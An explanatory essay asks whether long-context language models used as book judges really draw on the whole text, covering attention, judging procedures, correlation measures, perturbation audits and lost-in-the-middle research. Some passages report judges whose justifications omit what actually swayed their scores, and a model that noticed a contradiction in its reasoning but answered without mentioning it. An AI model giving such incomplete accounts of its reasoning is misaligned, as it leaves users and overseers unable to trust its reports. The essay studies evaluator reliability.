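# Whether Long-Context Language Model Judges Use an Entire Book

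## Long-context models as judges of books

A long-context language model can take in a text as long as a novel in a single input. People have begun to use such models to judge books. They supply the whole text, ask how good it is, and receive a review and a single rating, such as 3.5 stars out of 5. The model may base that rating on the whole book, or mostly on the opening, the ending, the publisher's description or the style of a few pages, and readers cannot tell which from the rating alone.

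Researchers call a language model in this role a *model judge*. It can score a text, compare two texts or check one text against another. Most are general-purpose models prompted to give a verdict, though a few research groups have trained models specifically to judge, using readers' reviews.

### Tokens, context windows and attention

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a novel of 90,000 words comes to about 120,000 tokens. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Google's developer guide *Long context* compares it to short-term memory. The window must hold the instructions as well as the book, and Anthropic also counts the model's reply and its "extended thinking", the working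 text that the model writes before the reply.

Early context windows held far less than a book. According to Google, they began at 8,000 tokens and grew to 32,000 and then 128,000. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (Yang and Jin, 2025) introduced LongStoryEval, a test collection of 600 recent English-language novels that average 121,000 tokens, with the longest at 397,000. Most models at the time accepted no more than 128,000 tokens, so Yang and Jin could test whole-book input only on the shorter novels. The 300 Chinese novels collected for *ChangJuan* (Yang, Wang and Jin, 2026) are longer, averaging 292,000 tokens.

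By late 2026, context windows are large enough to hold most novels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000, enough for seven average LongStoryEval novels or three average ChangJuan novels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a model released in September, lists 1 million tokens. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input, thinking and output. Some products offer less than the model allows. A guide from the software vendor AI Toolbox puts the Gemini app's window at 32,000 tokens for people without a paid plan, about a quarter of an average LongStoryEval novel.

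Inside the model, a mechanism called *attention* connects the tokens. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token j up to and including i, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

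The product q·k is large when query and key point the same way, d is the length of those two lists, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The model repeats the operation in many layers, with several sets of weights in each. When it writes the word "murderer" in a review, tokens from chapter 3 can therefore contribute to that word directly, without passing through the chapters in between. (Some models save computation by limiting part of their layers to nearby tokens, and rely on the remaining layers for long distances.)

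A model can attend to every earlier token, but attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so any given token may get a negligible share. A passage's position in the input can also affect how well the model uses it. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the model processes chapter 1 without any information from chapter 30. It can reinterpret the opening in light of the ending only in tokens that come after the ending. Google advises developers to put the question after a long text, where the question's tokens can attend to the whole text.

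### Why people want machine judges

A person reading 250 words a minute needs six hours to finish a 90,000-word novel. The stories in earlier test collections averaged between 79 and about 2,500 tokens, short enough for paid annotators to read and rate. Yang and Jin considered paying annotators impractical for texts above 100,000 tokens, so they used existing ratings from Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books. An editor with an unpublished manuscript has no such ratings. Yang and Jin name recommendation systems and feedback to writers as the main uses for automatic evaluation, and a writer may want that feedback before the book is finished.

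Having a model read a book is cheap by comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, so inputting the average LongStoryEval novel costs about $1. Long books can cost disproportionately more. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for inputs above 272,000 tokens, which brings the cost of the average ChangJuan novel to almost $6.

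Models can also write at this length. Gemini 4 Argon can produce up to a million tokens in one response, about 750,000 words by the estimate in Qué!'s *Gemini 4 'Argon' ya responde con un millón de tokens* (2026). A user can therefore get a novel-length draft from a prompt of a few lines, and can run the same prompt a thousand times. One person would need about three working years to read a thousand drafts of 90,000 words each. Anyone who wants to pick the best drafts, or train a model to write better ones, needs a faster way to compare them.

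### Four ways to score a novel

Suppose an editor wants a score for a mystery with thirty chapters of about 4,000 tokens each, or 120,000 in all. In chapter 3 a housekeeper burns a letter, and in chapter 28 the letter turns out to explain the murder. Yang and Jin compared four procedures the editor could use. Each produces written comments and scores on eight criteria, then an overall score. The criteria are plot, characters, writing, world-building, themes, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book meets the expectations set by its genre and premise.

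In *one-pass judging*, the editor puts all thirty chapters and the criteria into one input and asks for the scores. That input contains the burnt letter and its explanation word for word, along with the other 112,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues call this the "ultimate goal" for evaluating books, but they tested only other procedures. In the earlier comparison by Yang and Jin, one-pass judging agreed least well with readers for both of the models they tried it on.

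*Aggregation-based judging* takes thirty requests, one for each chapter. For chapter 28, the scoring model receives the book's title, genre and premise, the full text of the chapter, and a summary of the plot so far. The burnt letter is included only if it is in the summary. The editor then averages the thirty chapter scores. The scoring model receives every sentence of the novel, but never two full chapters in the same request. The average also weights all chapters equally, so a book with twenty-nine chapters scored 4.0 and a ruinous last chapter scored 1.0 still gets 3.9.

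*Incremental judging* also goes through the chapters in order, but it updates a single review and set of scores after each one. At chapter 28 of a 30-chapter book, the scoring model receives that chapter, a summary of the earlier ones, and the review and scores from chapter 27. It then updates the review and scores, and the versions it produces after chapter 30 are final. The procedure imitates a reader whose opinion changes while reading. A brilliant or clumsy revelation in chapter 28 can change the entire score, whereas under aggregation it directly affects only one of thirty chapter scores.

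*Summary-based judging* gives the scoring model a summary and a few excerpts instead of the whole novel. In Yang and Jin's version, a model works through the chapters, building up a plot summary and an analysis of the characters, and adds a few passages that show the style. Yang and colleagues instead join short neighbouring chapters into segments of at most 8,192 tokens, which would turn the editor's mystery into fifteen pairs of chapters. A model summarises each segment in detail, then compresses the fifteen summaries into one of about 4,096 tokens. The scoring model receives this summary, which is about one thirtieth as long as the book, along with the title, genre, premise and three excerpts from the beginning, middle and end. If the summary omits the letter, the solution in chapter 28 seems unsupported, and the judge may mark the plot down for a fault that the novel does not have.

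The procedures differ in cost partly because scores fluctuate. Yang and Jin found that commercial models gave varying scores to the same book even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so they averaged five runs. Aggregation-based and incremental judging process the whole book in every run, while summary-based judging needs one long reading and then five short ones. Newer prices narrow that gap for one-pass judging, since Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens when Claude Fable 5.2 reuses input stored from an earlier request. At that price, the input for a repeat run over the thirty chapters costs two or three cents.

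### Measuring agreement with readers

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers usually compare its scores with readers' average ratings over many books. Take four books:

| Book | Readers' average | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.4 | 3.5 |

*Kendall's tau* uses only the order of the books. Four books make six pairs, and the readers and the judge agree on which book is better in every pair except A and B. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random scores give a value near 0. Papers often multiply tau by 100, which makes it 67 here. When no two books tie, a tau of 20 means that the judge orders 60% of pairs the way readers do, and a tau of 50 means 75%. Ties, which are common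 when a judge gives round scores, require a corrected formula.

*Pearson correlation* uses the sizes of the scores as well. It measures how closely the points would lie to a straight line if one plotted the judge's scores against the readers' ratings:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a book's rating from readers, y is its score from the judge, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, both 3.9. The numerator is 0.28 and the denominator is about 0.37, so r is about 0.76. Pearson correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but it is not interchangeable with tau. For one set of scores by OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same Chinese novels, Yang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 66.5 and a tau of 45.6, both multiplied by 100. Neither measure reflects leniency, since both figures would be unchanged if the judge in the table added half a star to every book.

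### The argument for trusting a one-pass score

The case for trusting a one-pass score has five premises. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. *The book fits in the model's input.* The longest novel in LongStoryEval fills less than half of the input that GPT-6 Astra accepts. Nobody has to cut, split or condense anything, so no summary stands between the judge and the text.

2. *Every part of the book is available.* Attention gives the model a path from any page to the verdict. Google reports accuracy of about 99 percent when a request seeks a single fact in a long input, and a user who needs a hundred facts can send a hundred requests.

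3. *The model combines the parts.* Google describes a test with Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. A Gemini model received a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in its input, and translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. To translate a sentence, the model had to bring together words from the dictionary and rules from distant parts of the grammar. A plot asks for the same kind of work.

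4. *A request for a score makes the model combine them.* The criteria that Yang and Jin put to their judges include pace, climax, ending and the development of characters. No single chapter holds the answer to any of these. A model that is able to connect chapter 3 with chapter 28 has every reason to do so when the question is whether the plot holds together, and current models can write pages of working notes before they settle on a number.

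5. *Agreement with readers shows that it did.* Readers' ratings come from people who have read the books. If a judge ranks many books much as those readers do, the natural explanation is that both rankings have the same source, the full text. Yang and Jin chose novels published after the training data of their models ended, which means that the models could not have repeated reviews they had already seen.

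If all five premises hold, a one-pass score measures the quality of the whole book, and the editor can rely on it as they would on a report from someone who has read every page.

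## What counts as using a book

The argument for trusting a one-pass score conflates three senses of "using" a book. A judge has *access* to a passage if it can report what the passage says when asked. It is capable of *integration* if it can reach a conclusion that requires combining several distant passages. Its verdict shows *dependence* on a part of the book if changing that part in a way that matters changes the verdict.

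Suppose the housekeeper in the editor's mystery reads the letter before burning it in chapter 3, and the detective learns in chapter 28 that the letter named the heir. The question "What did the housekeeper burn?" tests access. "Who knew the heir's name before the murder?" requires integration, because neither chapter alone contains the answer. To test dependence, the editor has to alter the book. If the housekeeper instead burns the letter unopened, she has no motive and the solution no longer works, so a score that depends on the plot should fall.

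### How the three come apart

A judge with access may still fail at integration. It can quote both chapters accurately and then answer that nobody knew the heir's name. A question therefore tests integration only if no single passage can answer it. *PRELUDE* (2025), for example, has a model decide whether a newly written backstory for a character fits the original novel, and 88% of the items require evidence from more than one passage.

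Access does not guarantee dependence either. Suppose the editor replaces chapter 15 with a version in which the murdered man comes down to breakfast and nobody remarks on it. The judge answers every question about the breakfast correctly but still gives the novel the same 3.9. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) found something similar with short texts in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They inserted errors into model-written answers and asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain and score them. The score stayed the same for 54% of answers with factual errors and 57% of long-form answers with faults such as broken chronology. Usually the judge had not mentioned the error, but sometimes it described the error in its explanation and deducted nothing. Similarly, in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge identified a student's key mistake and still gave too many points.

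Newer judges do better but still miss a lot. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its scores after 63 to 65% of damaging edits to short conversations.

A judge can also be capable of integration but not use it when scoring. The editor rewrites chapter 3 so that the letter burns unopened. The judge correctly answers no when the editor asks whether the solution still works, but praises the plotting when asked only for a review and a score. The request can strongly affect how much a model detects. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checked chains of reasoning from which researchers had removed a step. They detected 31% of the omissions under a general prompt and 79% under a prompt that listed types of error. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of sound chains. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% and false alarms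 to 50%.

Models can even notice a contradiction unprompted and not mention it in their answer. In one example from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 identified two conflicting conditions in its working text, then picked one and returned a number without mentioning the conflict. Models are getting better at reporting such faults, too. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers changed one detail in each of 30 solvable problems to make it impossible, and three recent models each rejected 23 to 28 of the altered versions. However, a mechanics problem is far shorter than a novel, and an impossible load is a clearer fault than a character's weak motive.

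A score can depend on a chapter without the judge integrating that chapter with the rest of the book. In aggregation-based judging, ruining chapter 15 lowers the average score even though the scoring model never compares two full chapters.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers who study the inner workings of models faced this problem earlier. They can often train a small program, called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal numbers. *Before the Choice* (2026) reviews work showing that probes can recover properties the model does not need for its task. To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed the property and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) applied the same logic to long inputs. It shuffled and replaced words in the distant part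 of the text and found no notable effect on how well the models of the time predicted the next word overall.

For a book judge, dependence on part i is

Dᵢ = (S̄ − S̄ᵢ) / σ

S̄ is the mean score of the intact book over repeated runs, S̄ᵢ is the mean score with part i damaged, and σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run. If the mean falls from 3.9 to 3.6 and σ is 0.15, then D is 2. A value near 0 means the damage made no difference on average, and a negative value means the damage raised the score.

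The division by σ matters because a judge's scores fluctuate. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. If a fifth of ratings differ from that score by one point, σ is about 0.4, and the same fall of 0.3 gives a D of only 0.75. Yang and Jin suspect that scores fluctuate more with long inputs, because the model may focus on different and less relevant parts of the story each time.

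With n runs of each version, chance alone typically moves D by about √(2/n), or 0.63 for five runs and 0.2 for fifty, so a D of 0.75 from five runs is weak evidence. The raw drop in stars is also worth reporting, because a very consistent judge can have a large D from a trivial drop. If a judge gives the same score every time, σ is zero and D is undefined.

Any edit might disturb a score, including a harmless one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, dealt with this by making two kinds of altered paper. The damaging edits broke the link between results and conclusions, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. The harmless ones changed spelling, layout or active and passive voice. Their measure is

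z = |damaging effect − harmless effect| / σ(harmless effect)

where each effect is the average change in the review and the denominator is the spread of changes under harmless edits. They averaged z over the review's score, its tone and its attention to soundness. Twelve AI reviewing systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, got between 0.02 and 0.13. A simulated reviewer that always reported the flaw and lowered its score got 1.70. A book audit needs the same control, since a rewritten chapter differs from the original in style as well as in plot.

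### Hard cases

Take a detective novel whose last page reveals that the narrator is the murderer. The first page, a calm account of finding the body, turns out to be a lie. If the editor adds a line to page one that places the narrator in another city on the night of the murder, the page reads as well as ever, and only a judge that connects it with the ending has a reason to lower the score. The quality lies in the relation between the two pages, and damaging them one at a time does not fully measure that. The editor can also change both so that they match again, and compute

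Jᵢⱼ = (S̄ − S̄ᵢ − S̄ⱼ + S̄ᵢⱼ) / σ

Here S̄ᵢⱼ is the mean score with both parts changed. Suppose either change alone breaks the plot and lowers the score from 3.9 to 3.5, but the two changes match, so making both keeps the score at 3.9. The numerator is then 0.8. If the judge instead deducts 0.2 for each clumsy rewrite, the four scores are 3.9, 3.7, 3.7 and 3.5, and the numerator is 0.

A real case of this kind occurred in 1851, when the British edition of *Moby-Dick* appeared without its one-page epilogue, in which the narrator, Ishmael, survives the wreck. Without that page, the first-person opening no longer made sense, and several reviewers objected that a drowned man could not have told the story.

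The same edition also lacked chapter 25, on the use of sperm oil at coronations, and the plot still makes sense without it. Aristotle held in *Poetics* that something whose presence or absence makes no perceptible difference is not a real part of the whole. By that standard, a judge should give the same score after such a cut, so the correct D is zero. But if the editor replaces the chapter with gibberish, the score should fall. D therefore depends on both the part and the kind of damage, and auditors have to state both. The correct value can even be negative. Most critics of *Moby-Dick* regretted its digressions and might have preferred a shorter book.

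Another novel shows all its flaws on page one, and its wooden dialogue, clichés and confused point of view continue to the end. A judge that bases its score on the first page will be right about this book without depending on the rest. Damaging the middle further may not reveal this, because a score near the bottom of the scale can't fall much. Hassell and colleagues exclude items already at the bottom for this reason. The editor can instead improve the middle chapters and see whether the score rises. Judging many books by their first pages is still a poor policy, because a book can get worse after a good start. Wang, Gao and colleagues, in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, had people rate long fiction and found a "high-starting, low-ending" pattern in what models wrote.

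When one model summarizes the book and another scores the summary, "judge" can mean the whole procedure or the scoring model alone. If the summary omits the murdered man's breakfast, changing that detail in the book will not change the score, because the scoring model never receives it. The editor can damage the book and produce a new summary, which measures how much the whole procedure depends on the book, or damage the summary directly, which measures how much the scoring model depends on the summary. When Yang and Jin replaced GPT-4o summaries with ones by the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini, agreement with readers did not drop significantly. Either the GPT-4o-mini summaries contained everything that mattered, or the scoring models made little use of the difference.

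### Justified insensitivity and neglect

If a judge gives a book the same score after an alteration, either the alteration did not affect the book's quality (*justified insensitivity*) or it did and the judge failed to account for it (*neglect*). Running the judge more often cannot distinguish the two, because the score is unchanged in both cases.

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar in meaning two documents were when they differed in one sentence. Both versions were in the input, so the model only had to decide how much the difference mattered, not find a fact in a long text. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly perfect similarity scores to 19-sentence documents that differed only by a "not" in the middle sentence. The model may have neglected the reversed claim, or the scores may be fair for texts that share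 18 of their 19 sentences. The study does not settle which explanation is right, because it measured how scores respond to changes, not whether they are correct.

Deciding whether a judge should penalize an edit takes a human baseline. One kind comes from people who see the edit and decide whether it does harm. Doddapaneni and colleagues had students check every edit, and moved those that deserved no penalty into a separate "score-invariant" group. Three researchers who checked a sample for Dycke and Gurevych agreed that 90% of the edits meant to be damaging did undermine the paper. Without such a check, an audit would count it as a failure if the judge didn't penalize the other 10%.

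Another baseline uses readers who don't know that anything has changed. Each reads either the intact or the damaged novel, and the editor compares the average ratings. This can give a different answer because, as Aksoy and colleagues note from earlier research, people often overlook altered meanings in coherent text. Some reviewers in 1851 passed over Ishmael's apparent death. If ordinary readers' ratings don't change, a judge whose score also stays the same may be predicting those ratings well, but it wouldn't help an editor looking for plot holes. It is best to compare the readers with the judge by the raw drop in stars, because readers usually disagree with each other more than a judge varies between runs, and that larger spread would shrink the readers' D.

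### What a written justification shows

A review that gives correct details found only in chapter 28 shows that the judge had access to that chapter. It doesn't prove that the judge used the whole book, and the judge might have given the same score without chapter 28.

A judge's justification can omit what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as new or old, or as written by a human or a model, and then swapped the labels. The judges favoured responses labelled as new or human, but never mentioned the labels in their justifications. A justification can also mention something that did not determine the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint word for word but base its answer on something else, or restate the hint in order to reject it.

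If the judge writes its review before its score, the tokens of the score can attend to the review, so comments on chapter 28 can affect the score. When Doddapaneni and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for an explanation as well as a score, the share of long-form errors that left the score unchanged fell from 73% to 57%. But the share of harmless edits that left it unchanged also fell, from 83% to 71%, so the score had become more responsive to edits in general. To find out whether chapter 28 affects the score, the editor still has to change the chapter and have the judge score the book again.

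### Tests for the five premises

Each premise needs its own test. The wording of the request is critical when testing the fourth, because if the editor asks the judge to look for plot holes, the result shows only whether it can find them when told to. Testing the fifth requires a comparison with a judge that is given very little of the text, because readers' ratings may follow genre or style closely enough for a judge to match them without knowing the plot.

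| Premise | Test | Evidence against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The book fits in the input | Count the tokens, and check that the software passes on the whole file | Part of the text is missing |
| Every part is available | Ask about single passages from all parts of the book | Errors cluster in certain parts |
| The model combines the parts | Ask questions that need several distant passages, and separate questions about each passage | The model is right about each passage and wrong about the combination |
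| A request for a score makes it combine them | Alter connected passages, request an ordinary score, and compare with human readers | Readers' ratings fall and the judge's score does not |
| Agreement with readers shows that it did | Compare the judge with one that receives only the title, premise and first chapter | Both agree with readers equally well |

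## Whether position in the text changes what a model takes in

The second premise of the argument for one-pass scores is that every part of the book is available to the judge. This would be false if a model could report what happens in chapters 1 and 30 but missed facts in chapter 15. Researchers test this by moving the same passage to different places in a long input and asking the same question each time. If accuracy changes with the passage's position, the model has *position sensitivity*. Asking about a novel's chapters in their original order is a weaker test, because the facts in chapter 15 may be more obscure than those in chapter 1.

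### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), when context windows were small. The researchers gave models questions that people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had ranked as highly relevant to the question. For each of 2,655 questions, the researchers moved the answering passage to different places in the list. They counted a response as correct if it included one of the accepted answers.

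With 20 passages, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, and rose 9 points when it moved to the last. Its accuracy forms a U when plotted against the answer's position. The model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any passages, using what it had learned in training, which was better than it did when the answer was in the middle of the list. The dip was only four or five points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B's accuracy barely rose again when the answer was at the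 end. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on 500 questions, was more accurate but also had a U-shaped curve.

These inputs were short. Twenty passages came to about 2,900 tokens, less than one chapter of the editor's mystery.

In a second task, the models received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random, meaningless identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% at its worst position. That version got every pair right when the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions, so an editor can't count on it to help a judge with a novel.

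### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is *causal masking*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can take in information from the first token and pass it on in the next layer, so information from the opening reaches the final token by many routes. Another proposed cause is the *residual connection*, through which each layer adds its result to what a token already contains instead of replacing it. The last token, which the model uses to produce the next word, therefore keeps much of its own content.

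A toy calculation combines the two. Take 100 tokens and two layers. In each layer a token keeps half of its content and draws the other half equally from itself and all earlier tokens. The shares after two layers are the entries of

(½I + ½A)²

where I is the identity matrix and row i of A contains 1/i for each of the tokens 1 to i. In the bottom row, which describes the last token, 1.8% of the content comes from token 1, 0.7% from token 50 and 25.5% from token 100 itself. The result is lopsided, because token 99 contributes only 0.5%. Something else has to explain why models do well on the last few pages and not just the last word.

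*Position encodings*, which mark where each token is, may be part of the reason position matters, because many of them favour nearby tokens. MPT-30B-Instruct used ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance before the model computes its attention weights. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a token 100 places back keeps 37% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the current token, and one 500 places back keeps 0.7%. The penalty differs between sets of attention weights, so some sets can still give substantial weight to much more distant tokens.

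Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed masking, residual connections and position encodings together. They found that the interaction produced broad profiles of influence, often U-shaped, with a dip in the middle of the text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) goes further, claiming that the dip is structurally inevitable in deep models of this kind. It calculates that the U exists before training and deepens during it. However, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) concludes that neither masking nor residual connections alone force a U for every model and every kind of data. These theories describe how strongly a position can influence the output, but a trained model may still reliably find a fact at a position that has little influence by default.

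Results from 2023 also suggest that masking does not fully explain the dip in accuracy for information in the middle of the text. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, a model whose input tokens can attend to later ones as well as earlier ones. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions on inputs within the 2,048-token length used in its training, but the middle dip appeared on longer inputs.

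*Attention sinks* are another possible cause. Attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. It usually goes to the first token, often a marker with no meaning. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a measurement in which a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token. Adding a small gate, which lets the model scale down the output of attention, cut that to 4.8%.

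*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) attributes the advantage of the opening to attention sinks. But the attention in a sink goes to an empty marker, not to the text of chapter 1. When Rizwan and colleagues trained four tiny models with different designs, the size of the sink and the position bias varied independently. This is weak evidence about large models, because the gate's known effect on sinks did not appear in models this small.

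Training data could matter too. Examples used to teach models to follow instructions often put the instruction first, which might teach a model to favour the opening. Yet MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before that training, and the gap between its best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4 afterwards. Models may also be trained mostly on short texts and learn patterns that suit them. If so, developers could reduce the dip by training on long texts with important facts in the middle.

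### What happens as the input fills the window

Later studies often found no U-shaped pattern, or found a different shape. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on long computer programs, and most also did better when the relevant code was at the end. Llama-3.1-405B was only 40% accurate when the relevant code came first in 128,000 tokens of COBOL, an old business programming language.

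Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They measured length as a share of each model's context window. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling between 6% and 100% of each window. They placed short puzzles at the start, middle or end of unrelated text. In one puzzle, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states outright, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

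They defined the size of the middle dip as

(F − M) + (L − M)

where F, M and L are accuracy with the puzzle first, in the middle and last. The measure is 0 unless both ends beat the middle. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 95% would give a dip of 25 points.

The dip in accuracy for information in the middle was largest when the input filled about a quarter to two fifths of the context window. Once the input filled more than half the window, accuracy for information at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for information at the end held up. The U-shaped curve became a slope, with accuracy highest for the text closest to the question.

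The editor's 120,000-token mystery would fill 94% of a 128,000-token window but only 12% of a million-token window. If the pattern held, a judge with the smaller window would do worst on the opening chapters, and one with the larger window would do worst on the middle chapters. The second prediction goes well beyond the data, because no model in the study had a window above 128,000 tokens.

In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B answered 74% of reasoning questions correctly when it got the matching retrieval question right, and 35% when it got the retrieval question wrong. Guessing would give about 50%. Once retrieval succeeded, position made little difference to reasoning, and for some models almost none. Position therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects whether a model finds a fact. The statements in each puzzle were close together, though, so the result doesn't show that a model can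 connect a letter in chapter 3 with its explanation in chapter 28.

### Retrieval by position in 2026

In the most relevant recent test, *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted a paragraph of invented facts in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about 2 million tokens. For each model, they condensed the cycle to ten lengths, up to the limit of the model's context window, and placed the paragraph at ten depths in each version. The models answered some questions about stated facts and others that required an inference from those facts. They could not answer from memory because the facts were invented.

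| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts found, all lengths | Stated facts found, longest input | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | Almost none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | Almost none |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | Drop to about 80% halfway through |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | U-shaped, with inference near 50% in the middle |

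The middle dip therefore persists in some recent models and has almost disappeared in others, at least for a single planted paragraph. A large context window doesn't necessarily cause the dip, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the longest input and a nearly flat curve.

The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to say so if the answer was not in the text, the share of stated facts it found in the longest input fell from 89% to 72%. The failures were mostly in the middle and later parts of long inputs. Some apparent retrieval failures may therefore be refusals to answer. In another test, the researchers scattered ten facts through a full-length input. GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the centre, but the researchers ran only one quiz for each arrangement.

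A few developers publish results by depth. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), for a less prominent family of models, reports a loss of 4 to 6% in the middle half of inputs longer than 100,000 tokens. The scores available for the leading models mostly show how performance changes with length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists one long-context test, ProgramBench, and no test of retrieval by depth.

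MRCR v2 is a common long-context test. The model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, and has to reproduce one particular reply. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores for the version with eight identical requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. According to the software company CodingFleet, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74% in that range, but Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 got only 32.2%, so newer models evidently don't always do better on this test.

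GraphWalks instead gives the model a long list of connections between points and asks it to trace them. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on one version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Chroma's *Context Rot*, which tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation, found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

These averages don't show where in the input the errors occurred. A model with 90% accuracy overall could miss one fact in ten throughout the text, or find everything in the first and last thirds and miss three in ten in the middle third. An editor can check by planting facts in the manuscript and asking the model about them, but detecting a small drop takes many questions. If the judge finds 99% of facts in the opening third and 95% in the middle third, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points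 with 100 questions per third, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. With 300 questions per third, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance.

### Sparse attention

With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. *Sparse attention* reduces this work by having each token attend to only some of the earlier text. This does not necessarily mean that the model skips most of the book.

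DeepSeek (2026) describes one such design in its report on DeepSeek-V4, a family of models with million-token windows. In some layers, the model works as follows:

1. It compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry.
2. A small component called an indexer scores every earlier entry for its relevance to the current token.
3. The model attends only to the entries with the highest scores, along with a short stretch of the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

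The relevance of entry s to token t is

I(t,s) = Σₕ w(t,h) · max(0, q(t,h)·K(s))

Here K(s) is a short description of the entry, each q(t,h) is a query computed from the current token, and w(t,h) is the weight of that query. Other layers compress the text much more heavily but attend to all of it.

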